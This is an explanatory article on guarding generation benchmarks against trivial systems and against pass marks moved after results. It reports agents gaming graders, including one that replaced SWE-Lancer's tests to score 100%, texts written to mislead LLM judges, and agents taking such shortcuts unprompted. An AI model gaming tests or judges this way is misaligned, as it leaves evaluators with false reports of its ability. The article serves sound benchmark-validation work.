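# Guarding a generation benchmark against trivial systems and against pass marks moved after the results

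## What can go wrong between a score and a verdict?

A generation benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which an AI system produces open-ended output, such as a summary, a conversation, a computer program or the record of an agent's work, and a grader scores that output. An evaluator combines the scores into a single figure and compares it with a bar, which is the score, or set of conditions, that a system must reach to pass. The result is the verdict. Buyers use these verdicts to choose between products, and developers use them to sell. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes published evaluations as advertisements as much as scorecards.

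A verdict can be false in two ways. The system may reach the pass mark without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Or, after seeing the results, the evaluator may choose the prompt, the metric, the tasks to leave out or the pass mark itself in a way that lets the system pass.

### Open-ended output and its graders

Benchmarks have been part of machine learning since the late 1950s. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the classical form, in which researchers split a dataset into training and test parts and rank models by their results on the test part. When the expected answer is a label or one of several options, grading takes a single comparison. Open-ended tasks are harder to grade because they have many acceptable answers.

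Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the difficulty formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let *Q* be a question, *R* the system's response and *A* the set of all correct answers to *Q*. The grader has to decide whether *R* belongs to *A*. If *A* has one member, a program can compare two strings, but for most questions of interest *A* contains too many paraphrases to list. Biderman and colleagues add that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also the systems under test.

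Multiple choice avoids the problem by listing one correct answer among several wrong ones, but it also changes the task from producing an answer to telling answers apart. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options alone, without the questions, and it picked the right option for 41% of the items in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option academic test on which random guessing earns 10%. Evaluators can at least calculate the guessing rate as a starting point for a multiple-choice test, but they can't do the same for a summary or a program. The score for an empty or meaningless output depends on the grader, so the evaluator has to submit some of these outputs to find out.

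Evaluators of open-ended output mostly rely on three kinds of grader, with human experts as a slow and expensive check on them.

The oldest grading method compares a response with reference texts. A program checks whether the response matches a model answer exactly or contains it, or counts the short runs of words that the two texts share, as the metrics BLEU and ROUGE do. Such graders take little computation and give the same score every time. But they also give low scores to good answers in unexpected words, and *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a content-writing system, calls them often unsuitable for open-ended tasks for this reason. Using more references helps somewhat. *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025), for example, pairs each of its 50 questions with a set of desirable answers. A grader that searches for the right phrase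 can still make the opposite error and pass a response that lists every possible answer.

Executable tests suit code and agents (systems that use tools over many steps to reach a goal). The grader runs the program the system wrote, or inspects the state of the environment after the agent finishes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that reports a reserved flight. The test ignores the report and checks the airline's database for the reservation. These tests are fast and objective, but they cover only the cases their writers thought of, so a wrong program can pass.

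An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another system's outputs, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Judges can handle almost any kind of text, and *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites research in which they often match human opinion better than older metrics do. Their weaknesses, according to the survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), include sensitivity to small changes in the judge's prompt, a preference for longer texts, and dependence on commercial models that their owners update without regard to the benchmarks that use them. Consistent scores also do not prove that a judge is accurate. The judge in *Aegix Pulse* gave fairly stable scores when the grading was repeated, but the effects it found did not always go in the same direction as those in the part of the data that people reviewed.

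### From one output to a verdict

A hypothetical benchmark for summarising books has 200 tasks, each with one chapter and an instruction to summarise it. Because a language model rarely writes the same text twice, the system attempts each chapter three times, producing 600 outputs. An LLM judge marks each output as a success or a failure. A chapter's item score is the share of its three attempts that succeeded, and the aggregate is the mean of the 200 item scores. The evaluator has set the bar at 70%. If the judge marks 432 outputs as successes, the aggregate is 432/600, or 72%, and the system clears the bar.

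Now suppose that 60 of those 432 outputs are empty files that the scoring code credited because of a fault. Each is a void pass, meaning an output that the grader scored as a success although the system did not do the task. Counting them as failures lowers the aggregate to 372/600, or 62%, and reverses the verdict. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) records a similar case, in which an agent given a chapter-summary task read the file, stopped without writing anything and received full marks.

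In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two conditions, and a system can exploit a failure of either. Task validity requires that a system can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. This fails when the task can be passed without the ability, as on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, where an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. Outcome validity requires that the grader report success if and only if the system succeeded at the task, and the empty summaries violate this condition.

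The evaluator's flexibility enters differently, and the outputs may be entirely sound. Take another system on the same benchmark, for which the judge marks 408 of the 600 outputs as successes. The aggregate is 68%, just short. Suppose that the successes fall as follows:

| Successful attempts out of three | Chapters | Successful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 112 | 336 |
| 2 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
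| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 408 |

If the evaluator now counts a chapter as done when any of its three attempts succeeded, the aggregate becomes 160/200, or 80%, and the system passes. If all three attempts must succeed, the aggregate is 112/200, or 56%. Anthropic recommends the first kind of rule for tools where one success is enough and the second for agents that customers depend on every time. An evaluator could have defended any of these rules before the run. But once the evaluator can see which rule produces a pass, the 70% bar no longer constrains the verdict.

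After seeing the results, the evaluator can change more than the aggregation method. They can also reword the judge's rubric, drop chapters that now seem unfair, rerun the system with a better prompt, or decide that the pass mark should have been 65%.

A verdict can also err in the other direction, failing a system that has the ability at the level the bar stands for (a false fail) rather than passing one that lacks it (a false pass). Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the benchmark's faults were repaired and the software around the model was replaced with something less restrictive. The person who found the faults worked for the company that had built the model. The repairs may all have been right. Banning later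 changes is not enough, because graders do have faults, and the people most motivated to look for them often have an interest in the result.

### Configuration, seeds and transcripts

The configuration is everything that determines a run apart from chance: the model version, the prompts, the decoding settings (which control how the model picks each next word), the tools, the budget, the grader and the scoring code. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe the configuration of one evaluation on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges. Agents attempted each challenge ten times, for a total of 400 attempts. In each attempt they could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), run commands and Python code in an isolated machine, and submit as many answers as they liked. Changing any of these settings, for example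 by allowing only one submission, would have made a different test under the same name. The company that hosts the model also matters, because different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns. That document is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies.

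Chance affects an evaluation at two points, and each has its own seed, a number from which a program derives a repeatable series of random choices. The task seed fixes which task instances the evaluator draws or generates. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), for instance, used seed 42 to draw 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, so anyone with the same data and code can draw the same 2,000. The sampling seed fixes the random choices the model makes while generating text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely one.

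Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the sampling seed often does not make a run exactly repeatable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for example because the host processes requests together in batches whose composition changes. Fixing the seed therefore reduces random variation but does not eliminate it, so the evaluator has to keep the outputs themselves.

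The transcript is the full record of a run: inputs, outputs, tool calls and any visible reasoning. In the summary example, nobody could tell from the aggregate of 72% that 60 files were empty, but anyone who opened one of those 60 transcripts would see the problem at once.

### Why neither failure needs dishonesty

It is tempting to describe all this as cheating, by machines or by people, and sometimes the word fits. Usually it explains too much.

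Training alone can lead a system to exploit a benchmark, because it changes the model in whatever direction raises the score, whether through skill or a shortcut. No one had to tell Chandak and colleagues' small model to exploit the wording of the options, because it never saw a question and could learn only from patterns in the options. Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people compete on it, describes the same process across a whole field, as developers come to build models that exploit accidents of the test data. Some void passes occur even without optimisation. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* attributes the pass for the unwritten chapter summary entirely to the scoring and finds no attempt by the agent to exploit it.

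An evaluator who hopes for a particular result can reach a wrong verdict through a series of reasonable decisions. Social scientists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom, and language models add more of them. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) lists the prompt, the model, the decoding settings and the method of extracting an answer from free text, and warns that subtle changes in them can shift results greatly and unpredictably. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) models a researcher who makes a false claim look supported without altering the data, only by choosing among configurations.

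That researcher is opportunistic by design. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a study of how agents handle unanswerable questions, gives a more ordinary example. Its appendix sorts the study's decisions by when they were made. The author added one answer parser after inspecting raw outputs and noticing that models were stating their decisions in different but equivalent words, and chose a margin of five percentage points after the estimate was known. Both choices are easy to justify, and readers can discount them only because the appendix labels them as late.

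Protecting against one of these failures does little to protect against the other, because they leave different evidence. Reading the transcripts can reveal an empty summary, but not that an evaluator tried three aggregation rules and reported one. Checking the report against a dated plan would reveal the switch of rules, but an evaluator can follow a plan exactly and still use a grader that gives marks to empty output.

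### The four safeguards

When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened draft guidance for comment in January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. There are two safeguards against trivial systems and two against pass marks moved after the results.

- Against the system's shortcut, the evaluator first scores trivial systems, which lack the tested ability by construction (one returns nothing, another a constant text or a copy of its input), and sets the bar above the trivial floor, the highest score that any of them reaches.
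- Against the evaluator's flexibility, the evaluator registers a fixed configuration and its seeds through pre-registration, a dated and unalterable record of the plan that exists before the results do.
- Also against the evaluator's flexibility, a rule forbids moving the bar once results are in and treats any other post hoc adjustment, meaning a change to the metric, exclusions or configuration after someone has seen results, as illegitimate unless it appears as an amendment, a disclosed and dated change to the registered plan with its reason.
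- Against the system's shortcut again, a result that clears the bar remains a nominal pass until people have read the transcripts and completed adjudication, the step in which they decide, by rules fixed in advance, whether the pass stands.

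## How can a system pass without doing the task?

A trivial system can score well only if the grader rewards something that output can have without the tested ability. The grader might reward similarity to typical answers, similarity to the question, an unchanged database, or wording that misleads an LLM judge. Researchers encountered the first of these in image captioning and dialogue systems, well before LLM judges existed.

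### One sentence for every item

In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) tested how well a system could score by returning the same sentence for every test item, whatever the picture or conversation. For each of seven benchmarks, they searched the training data for the sentence that would earn the highest BLEU score this way, then compared that score with those of published systems.

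| Benchmark | Sentence (some in translation) | BLEU of the sentence | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD, videos | "A man is playing" | 30.6 | – | 47.9 |
| VATEX, videos, in Chinese | "In a room, a man in black is dancing" | 21.7 | 24.8 | 32.6 |
| COCO, images, in Japanese | "A person who is skiing stands" | 16.3 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| VATEX, videos, in English | "A man is working out in front of a group of people" | 14.0 | 28.5 | 39.1 |
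| Flickr30k, images | "A man in a blue shirt standing in front of a building" | 12.2 | 19.9 | 27.1 |
| COCO, images, in English | "A pizza is sitting on top of a table" | 9.1 | – | 34.4 |
| DailyDialog, conversation | "Where do you want to go?" | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

The way BLEU works explains much of this. Let P₁ be the share of single words in the output that also occur in a reference text, P₂ the share of word pairs, and so on up to runs of four. Then

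BLEU = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

where b is a penalty for output shorter than the references, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. MSVD has up to 41 reference captions per video, and a run of words counts if any one of them contains it. For most videos in which a man does something, at least one of 41 people is likely to have written "a man is". On single words alone, the sentence scored 73.8.

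Caglayan and colleagues also measured how little the informative words affect the score. Human captions for COCO scored 19.95 against the other human captions. Replacing every "people" with a meaningless token lowered the score by 0.42 points, while replacing every "a" lowered it by 10.75. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered it by about a third of a point, so a captioning system that could not tell women from men would score almost as well as one that could.

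The results differ greatly between benchmarks. In Japanese, the fixed sentence beat a system that captioned images in English and translated the captions, but in English, on the same images, it scored far below the competing systems. "A man is playing" would pass a bar of 30 BLEU on MSVD, but no single sentence from the training data would reach that bar on COCO. An evaluator could hardly have predicted this from the name of the metric. The choice of metric also matters. CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives rare phrases more weight than common ones, gave the MSVD sentence 0.15 and the best system 0.78. BERTScore, which compares meanings as a language model represents them, separated trivial and trained systems less clearly. On the VATEX development data, the fixed English sentence scored 0.500 and a trained baseline scored 0.605.

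The search that found these sentences used the test set's own references, an advantage a trivial system would lack. Their scores are best read as a rough upper limit on what a constant answer could get under BLEU, not as what a random stock phrase would get.

### Generic replies in conversation

On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, the fixed question scored close to real systems. It even outscored the weaker one on METEOR, an overlap metric that allows for synonyms, by 10.9 to 9.7. This is partly because the real systems scored so low.

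Good replies to the same remark can have nothing in common. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests going to see a film. The reference reply rejects the idea and asks for something active. The system's reply accepts it and mentions a film about Turing, which is sensible but gets a BLEU score of 0. Across replies to Twitter conversations, the best overlap metric had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, while two groups of human raters had a correlation of 0.95 with each other. On technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, none of the metrics had a correlation with human ratings distinguishable from zero. Replies close in length to the reference also scored higher on BLEU than the rest, although people rated the two groups about equally. When good replies score close to zero, a bland reply can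 beat them with a low score.

Systems can drift towards bland replies without being designed to. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, trained chatbots on DailyDialog and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the real reply and to "I don't know." The baseline model gave "I don't know" the higher probability for 71.5% of the training prompts, even though it had trained on the real replies. Filtering generic exchanges out of the data lowered the figure to 62.1%, and better training settings on the unfiltered data brought it below 5%. These figures are based on the models' own probabilities, so they are not evidence that any grader was fooled. However, a benchmark that is lenient towards generic replies is lenient towards the kind of reply a badly tuned chatbot produces.

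Dialogue systems that handle bookings have a firmer test of success, such as whether the system gave the phone number of a suitable restaurant, but it has weaknesses too. On MultiWOZ, a benchmark of about 10,000 conversations on travel and tourism, the scoring program checks the replies for placeholders that stand for names and numbers. In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) note that the standard metrics ignore variety, so formulaic replies don't lower a system's score. They also found that 174 of the 1,000 test conversations had goals that already appeared in the training or validation data. In theory, a system could memorise the whole database instead of looking anything up.

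### Copying the input

In some tasks, the input is already close to the answer. The clearest example is text simplification (rewriting a passage in easier language), because a good simplification keeps most of the original.

Suppose the input is "The physician administered the medication to the patient in the morning" and the only reference is "The doctor gave the medicine to the patient in the morning". One system returns the input unchanged. Another writes "A doctor gave the patient some medicine that morning".

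| Matches with the reference | Copy of the input | Real simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 11 | 6 of 9 |
| Runs of two | 5 of 10 | 3 of 8 |
| Runs of three | 4 of 9 | 1 of 7 |
| Runs of four | 3 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| BLEU | 49.6 | 0 |

The unchanged copy of the input scores almost 50 BLEU, while the real attempt at simplification scores zero because one of the four n-gram precisions that BLEU multiplies together is zero. Evaluators normally add up the counts over a whole test set, which removes such zeros, but copying keeps its advantage wherever the references stay close to the original sentences. BLEU compares the output only with the reference, not with the input, so the score doesn't show that the hard words are still there.

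Copying the input lowers a system's score in translation between languages, because a copied sentence shares few words with a reference in another language. Khayrallah and Sedoc describe a 2018 analysis in which Ott and colleagues nonetheless found too many copied sentences in the output of neural translation systems. The systems seldom started copying, but once they had started they were likely to continue. If such a system were evaluated on simplification instead, the same copying would raise its score.

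### When doing nothing is the right result

In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a company's rules. The do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks because some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing or refunding a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, sees that the ticket is non-refundable and declines.

The grader compares the final state of the database with the expected state, and on some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain a required piece of text. When a customer requests a forbidden refund, the expected state is the original one, and these tasks require no text, so an agent that returned nothing passed. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were of this kind, and this agent's scores matched those shares exactly. Because it does the same thing every time, it scores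 38% on the airline tasks whether it must succeed in only one of several attempts or in all of them.

An agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time, scored 35% on the airline tasks. This is lower than the score of an agent that does nothing, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is less capable, because the score combines passes on impossible tasks with passes on the others. The GPT-4o agent could have solved anywhere from none of the other tasks, if all its passes came on impossible ones, to 56% of them (35/62), if it failed every impossible task, perhaps by granting refunds it should have refused.

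Zhu and colleagues list this fault under task validity in one place and under outcome validity in another. Both classifications are defensible. If success means an unchanged database, the silent agent succeeded without the ability being tested, so the task is at fault. If success means a correct refusal, the silent agent failed and the grader wrongly passed it.

The paper warns that its findings describe the benchmarks at the time of writing and that later revisions may give different results, so the 38% applies to the 2025 version. The obvious fix is to require the agent to tell the customer why the request is impossible. This stops the silent agent from passing, but an agent that sends every customer the same refusal might still pass if the check looks only for a few words. Reporting results on the impossible tasks separately would expose both agents.

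A second trivial agent printed the entire database as its answer and passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It left the database unchanged, so it passed the same impossible tasks as the silent agent. Its additional passes came from tasks where the grader only searched the reply for text copied from the database.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, includes questions whose correct answer is "N/A", and its LLM judge accepted an empty reply to them. In KernelBench, the task is to write fast programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark tests them on random numbers. One function in it computes relu(x − 2), which equals zero for every x up to 2. Another takes the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive shares adding up to one, so the mean is always 1/n. A program that ignores its input and returns a constant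 is always right for the second function, and is right for the first whenever no test number exceeds 2. More broadly, Zhu and colleagues estimate that gaps in KernelBench's tests raised its correctness rates by 31 percentage points.

### Signs of success in place of success

A grader often can't observe what it is meant to check, so it looks for a trace. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database log for a certain command and counted the attack as done even if the command had never run. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

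*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), a later audit, examines a benchmark with tools based on FHIR, a standard for clinical records. When the agent uses a tool to write to a record, the tool reports that the write succeeded, but the benchmark stores nothing. The maintainers chose this behaviour and documented it. However, the grader relies on the tool's message, so a pass shows only that the agent received a confirmation. The audit also covered all 25 tools in AgentDojo, another agent benchmark, and found at least five that did not do what they reported.

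On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the agent could change the tests used to grade it. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could write to the file system that held it and replace the archive's contents without the password. Zhu and colleagues built an agent that swapped the tests for one that always passes, and it scored 100% without completing any of the jobs.

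Zhu and colleagues reported the SWE-Lancer and CVE-Bench faults in their work on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they drew up after studying 17 agent benchmarks and the faults others had reported. It has ten checks on the tasks, twenty on the grading and thirteen on the reporting. Several concern trivial passes: whether a system could succeed by listing every possible answer, whether the expected state is complex enough that a trivial change won't match it, and whether the agent has any access to the correct answers. The last check is whether the benchmark's developers report the result of a trivial agent. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found faults in task validity in seven, in outcome validity in seven, and in reporting in all ten. WebArena, OSWorld, MLE-bench and KernelBench had not reported a trivial agent's result. A silent agent can score 0%, as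 it did on BIRD, the checklist's worked example, where the system must write a database query that returns the right rows.

The checklist depends on the judgement of whoever fills it in. Zhu and colleagues fault WebArena in their main text for using an LLM judge without validating it, but they give it the point for that check in their detailed assessment.

### Judges swayed by something other than content

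Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested whether an LLM judge would reject replies that had nothing to do with the question. They submitted systems that returned the same text for all 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. For each instruction, the judge, a version of GPT-4, compared the system's answer with one from a reference model and picked the better. The main score was the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

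Zheng and colleagues first tried persuasion, submitting texts that contained requests to be chosen or claims to be accurate and complete. Each had a win rate under 1%. They then wrote a text by hand to mislead the judge, and its win rate was 76.8%. A more elaborate version reached 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard. People comparing the answers would have given it no wins. Similar texts scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best model had 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best model had 8.96. Zheng and colleagues prepared the texts without using the benchmarks' own questions.

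The correction for length helped the misleading replies, which were short. The best of them won 76.9% without the correction and almost ten points more with it.

The hand-written text at first did much worse with other judges, winning only 2.9% with a small Llama 3 model and 0.4% with a larger one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models are harder to mislead because they follow instructions less well. After further work on the text, it won about 95% with both judges. The low figures therefore reflected how poorly the first text suited these judges and didn't show that the judges were safe. A judge's agreement with people doesn't show that it is safe either. The larger Llama judge matched the majority of human raters 68.8% of the time and a GPT-4 judge 69.2%, slightly more than the 65.7% for individual human raters.

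All these numbers come from models from 2023 and 2024, and the benchmarks have since changed judges. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that the documentation of Arena-Hard v2.0 lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, with an adjustment for style, while the code uses GPT-4.1 by default. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) still uses AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, but with newer open models as judges. Neither paper repeats the constant-reply test. The figure of 86.5% for one GPT-4 version is weak evidence about the judges now in use, but they can't be assumed to be immune either. Arena-Hard v2.0 shows its judge each pair of answers in both orders, which is not a sufficient defence by itself because Zheng and colleagues designed their text to win in either position.

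Judges also err when nobody is trying to mislead them. If a judge receives two identical answers, the only correct verdict is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) calls any other verdict "dark current", after the current a light sensor produces in darkness, and proposes measuring it before anyone relies on a judge. In its main study, with 102 items, the judge passed this test but fell short on a separate test of usefulness. Other configurations were useful but did not meet the standard for a low rate of false preferences. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which introduces a software library for testing judges, found no configuration that was reliable throughout. Minor changes in formatting or wording affected the judges. A judge can also get the content wrong. On WebArena, a judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes of walking and 8 of driving, 53 in all, to a question about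 travel time. The correct answer was 63 minutes.

### Weak metrics and attacked ones

The silent agent on τ-bench and the misleading text on AlpacaEval 2.0 both beat respectable models, but they call for different remedies. The τ-bench grader could be beaten by accident, since an agent that crashed on startup would have earned the same 38%. The AlpacaEval judge gave under 1% to constant replies that only asked for a good mark, and it failed only when skilled people worked to deceive it. One can tell the cases apart by asking whether someone who knew nothing about the grader could have produced the output. Such a person could have produced empty replies, copies or "I don't know", but not the text of Zheng and colleagues or the agent that replaced the tests on SWE-Lancer.

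The single sentences of Caglayan and colleagues fall in between. Each is an ordinary caption or question that a poor system might well produce, but finding the best one required searching the test references.

A weak metric distorts the scores of honest systems. Any agent on τ-bench that gave up early on an impossible task got the point, so the fault affected every score on the leaderboard, some more than others. A metric that fails only under attack may still rank honest systems reasonably well. It becomes dangerous when people can gain from attacking it, and Zheng and colleagues note that a high win rate brings publicity to a new model.

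However, people are not the only source of such exploits. Training can find them, and capable agents have taken SWE-Lancer-style shortcuts in real runs without being told to. A low score for trivial outputs therefore rules out accidental passes but not exploits. An evaluator in 2024 who used only the plainly persuasive texts as trivial systems would have put the trivial floor of AlpacaEval 2.0 below 1%, even though another constant reply could achieve an 86.5% win rate.

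## How can trivial systems test the bar before anyone is scored?

Before scoring any real system, an evaluator can submit outputs that should fail and see how the grader scores them. This check needs no model and very little computing time, and it is useful even when a benchmark seems to rank models sensibly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models used in place of survey respondents, points out that researchers who compare models only with one another can miss that all of them do worse than a simple statistical method. Adding three to five such methods to the comparison takes almost no computation.

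### A set of trivial systems

Each trivial system should lack the tested ability in a different way, so that a high score points to a particular fault in the grader. For the hypothetical benchmark of book chapters, six systems make a reasonable set.

| Trivial system | What it returns for each chapter | What a high score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | An empty file | The grader treats missing work or a crash as success |
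| Constant text | "The chapter describes an important turning point" | The grader rewards text that resembles typical answers |
| Copied prompt | The instruction and the chapter, unchanged | The grader rewards similarity to the input |
| Good answer to a different prompt | A careful summary of another chapter | The grader rewards good writing without checking relevance |
| Repeated text | One sentence from the chapter, fifty times over | The grader rewards length, or credits the same point repeatedly |
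| Filled-in template | "In this chapter, … meets … and must make a choice", with names from the text | The grader rewards keywords or format |

The summary of another chapter is the hardest of these to reject, because it is fluent, sensible and roughly the right length. The evaluator can create this test by shuffling the reference answers so that each goes with the wrong prompt. If an LLM judge still gives these answers 60 marks out of 100, only the remaining 40 can come from being about the right chapter.

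Copies and templates have done well in style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence in another style. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021) describes earlier work on a related task, sentiment transfer, which turns a negative review into a positive one or the reverse. In that work, the unchanged review got the highest BLEU score. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that a crude template can also game the evaluation by attaching words typical of the target style to the original sentence.

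*MLOps-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks, doesn't test its graders with empty patches or syntax errors because they don't resemble the ways agents really fail. Instead, it generates a plausible solution with a bug in it, and accepts a task only if the buggy solution fails for the intended reason. This is a more demanding test of the grader and worth adding, but it can't replace testing with an empty output, because a grader can reject a plausible mistake and still accept an empty output. On τ-bench, for example, an agent that wrongly granted a refund would fail the same task that the silent agent passed.

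### The trivial floor and the rescaled score

Passing a bar at or below the trivial floor *f*, the best score among the trivial systems, doesn't show that a system has the ability, because a system without it has already scored that high. The bar also needs to be some distance above the floor, because the scores of a trivial system that picks its answers at random vary between runs, and a single run may understate how high it can score.

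Even a bar well above the floor can be misleading, because part of every score may have come free. Suppose a real system passes every task that the trivial system passes, which is a share *f* of the benchmark, and also solves a share *a* of the remaining tasks. Its score is then

*s* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

and solving for *a* gives the rescaled score:

*a* = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

The silent agent scored 0.38 on τ-bench's airline tasks. With that as the floor, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.12/0.62, or 0.19, so a system that appears to solve half the tasks has shown that it can solve about a fifth of those the silent agent fails. An evaluator who wants systems to solve 70% of those tasks would have to set the bar at 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.70, or 0.81. The same formula corrects a multiple-choice score for guessing, with the guessing rate as the floor.

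The formula assumes that the ability shows only on items the trivial system fails. This is not quite true of τ-bench, where a proper refusal takes skill but earns no credit after rescaling. Real systems also sometimes fail tasks that trivial ones pass, so 0.19 is only the lowest share of the remaining tasks that an agent scoring 0.50 could have passed. If the agent had failed every impossible task, the share would be 0.50/0.62, or 0.81. The GPT-4o agent's 0.35 rescales to −0.05, which means that it failed some tasks that the silent agent passed.

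An evaluator who has the results for each item can avoid the assumption by reporting two scores, one for the items that every trivial system fails and one for the rest. This also deals with a weakness in using the highest score from any one trivial system as the floor. If empty output passes 38% of the tasks and a copied prompt passes a different 20%, the floor is 0.38, but a system that used the right trick on each task would score 0.58.

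### Conditions that must hold in the same output

Evaluators often want several qualities at once, but if the bar checks each one separately, a mixture of trivial outputs can pass. Suppose a chatbot benchmark has 100 prompts, and the bar requires that at least half the replies be relevant and at least half differ from every other reply. A system answers 50 of the prompts with "That's interesting, tell me more", which is relevant to almost any remark, and the other 50 with different sentences picked at random from a novel. It passes with 50% on relevance and 50% on variety. If the bar counted only replies that are both relevant and different from the rest, the system would score zero.

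Separate averages put only loose limits on the joint result. If a share *a* of outputs meets one condition and a share *b* meets another, the share that meets both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. If two conditions each average 90%, at least 80% of the outputs meet both. If three conditions each average 80%, as few as 40% of the outputs may meet all three.

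Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, showed that a trivial system can score higher than published systems. They measured style, meaning and fluency on a dataset for rewriting sentences between informal and formal English. Their trivial system copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style.

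| System | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Combined after averaging | Combined per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Published system, 2019 | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| Published system, 2020 | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| Human-written references | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

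The "combined after averaging" column gives the geometric mean of the three qualities' averages over the whole test set. The trivial system narrowly beat both published ones by this method. For the last column, Krishna and colleagues multiplied the three scores for each sentence and then averaged the products. Style and fluency count as 0 or 1 for a single sentence, so a copy in the wrong style scores 0, however well it keeps the meaning. The trivial system's score fell to 7.3, well below the published systems' scores. Krishna and colleagues were also promoting a system of their own, but it beat the published ones under both methods.

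Of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed, only three measured performance by combining the qualities for each sentence. Copying alone scored 33.3 under the weaker method, so an evaluator who tried copying but not the mixture would have set the floor far too low. The best trivial system can also change with the scoring rule, so an evaluator who changes the rule has to measure the floor again. On a second dataset, for imitating Shakespeare, the mixture beat plain copying when the qualities were combined after averaging (51.6 to 37.1) but lost to it when they were combined per sentence (4.1 to 7.2).

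### A reference solution that must pass

A grader that rejects everything has a trivial floor of zero, which makes it look good. To rule this out, the evaluator needs a positive control, meaning a reference solution that is known to be correct and must pass. Krishna and colleagues' human-written references serve this purpose. They scored 83.8 per sentence rather than 100, partly because the automatic classifiers rejected some of them for style or fluency. When the reference can't reach full marks, its score can replace the 1 in the rescaling formula. The 2019 system's 20.0 then becomes (20.0 − 7.3)/(83.8 − 7.3), or 0.17.

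*Anchor* (2026) reports both kinds of control for 300 tasks in Odoo, a business software package. The reference solution received full marks on every task. When the developers started each task and ran the grader without an agent, it gave zero every time, which rules out tasks that begin already solved. They also looked for runs with a perfect score that had beaten the reference solution, and found none. Such a run would have indicated a fault, because the reference was supposed to be the best possible solution.

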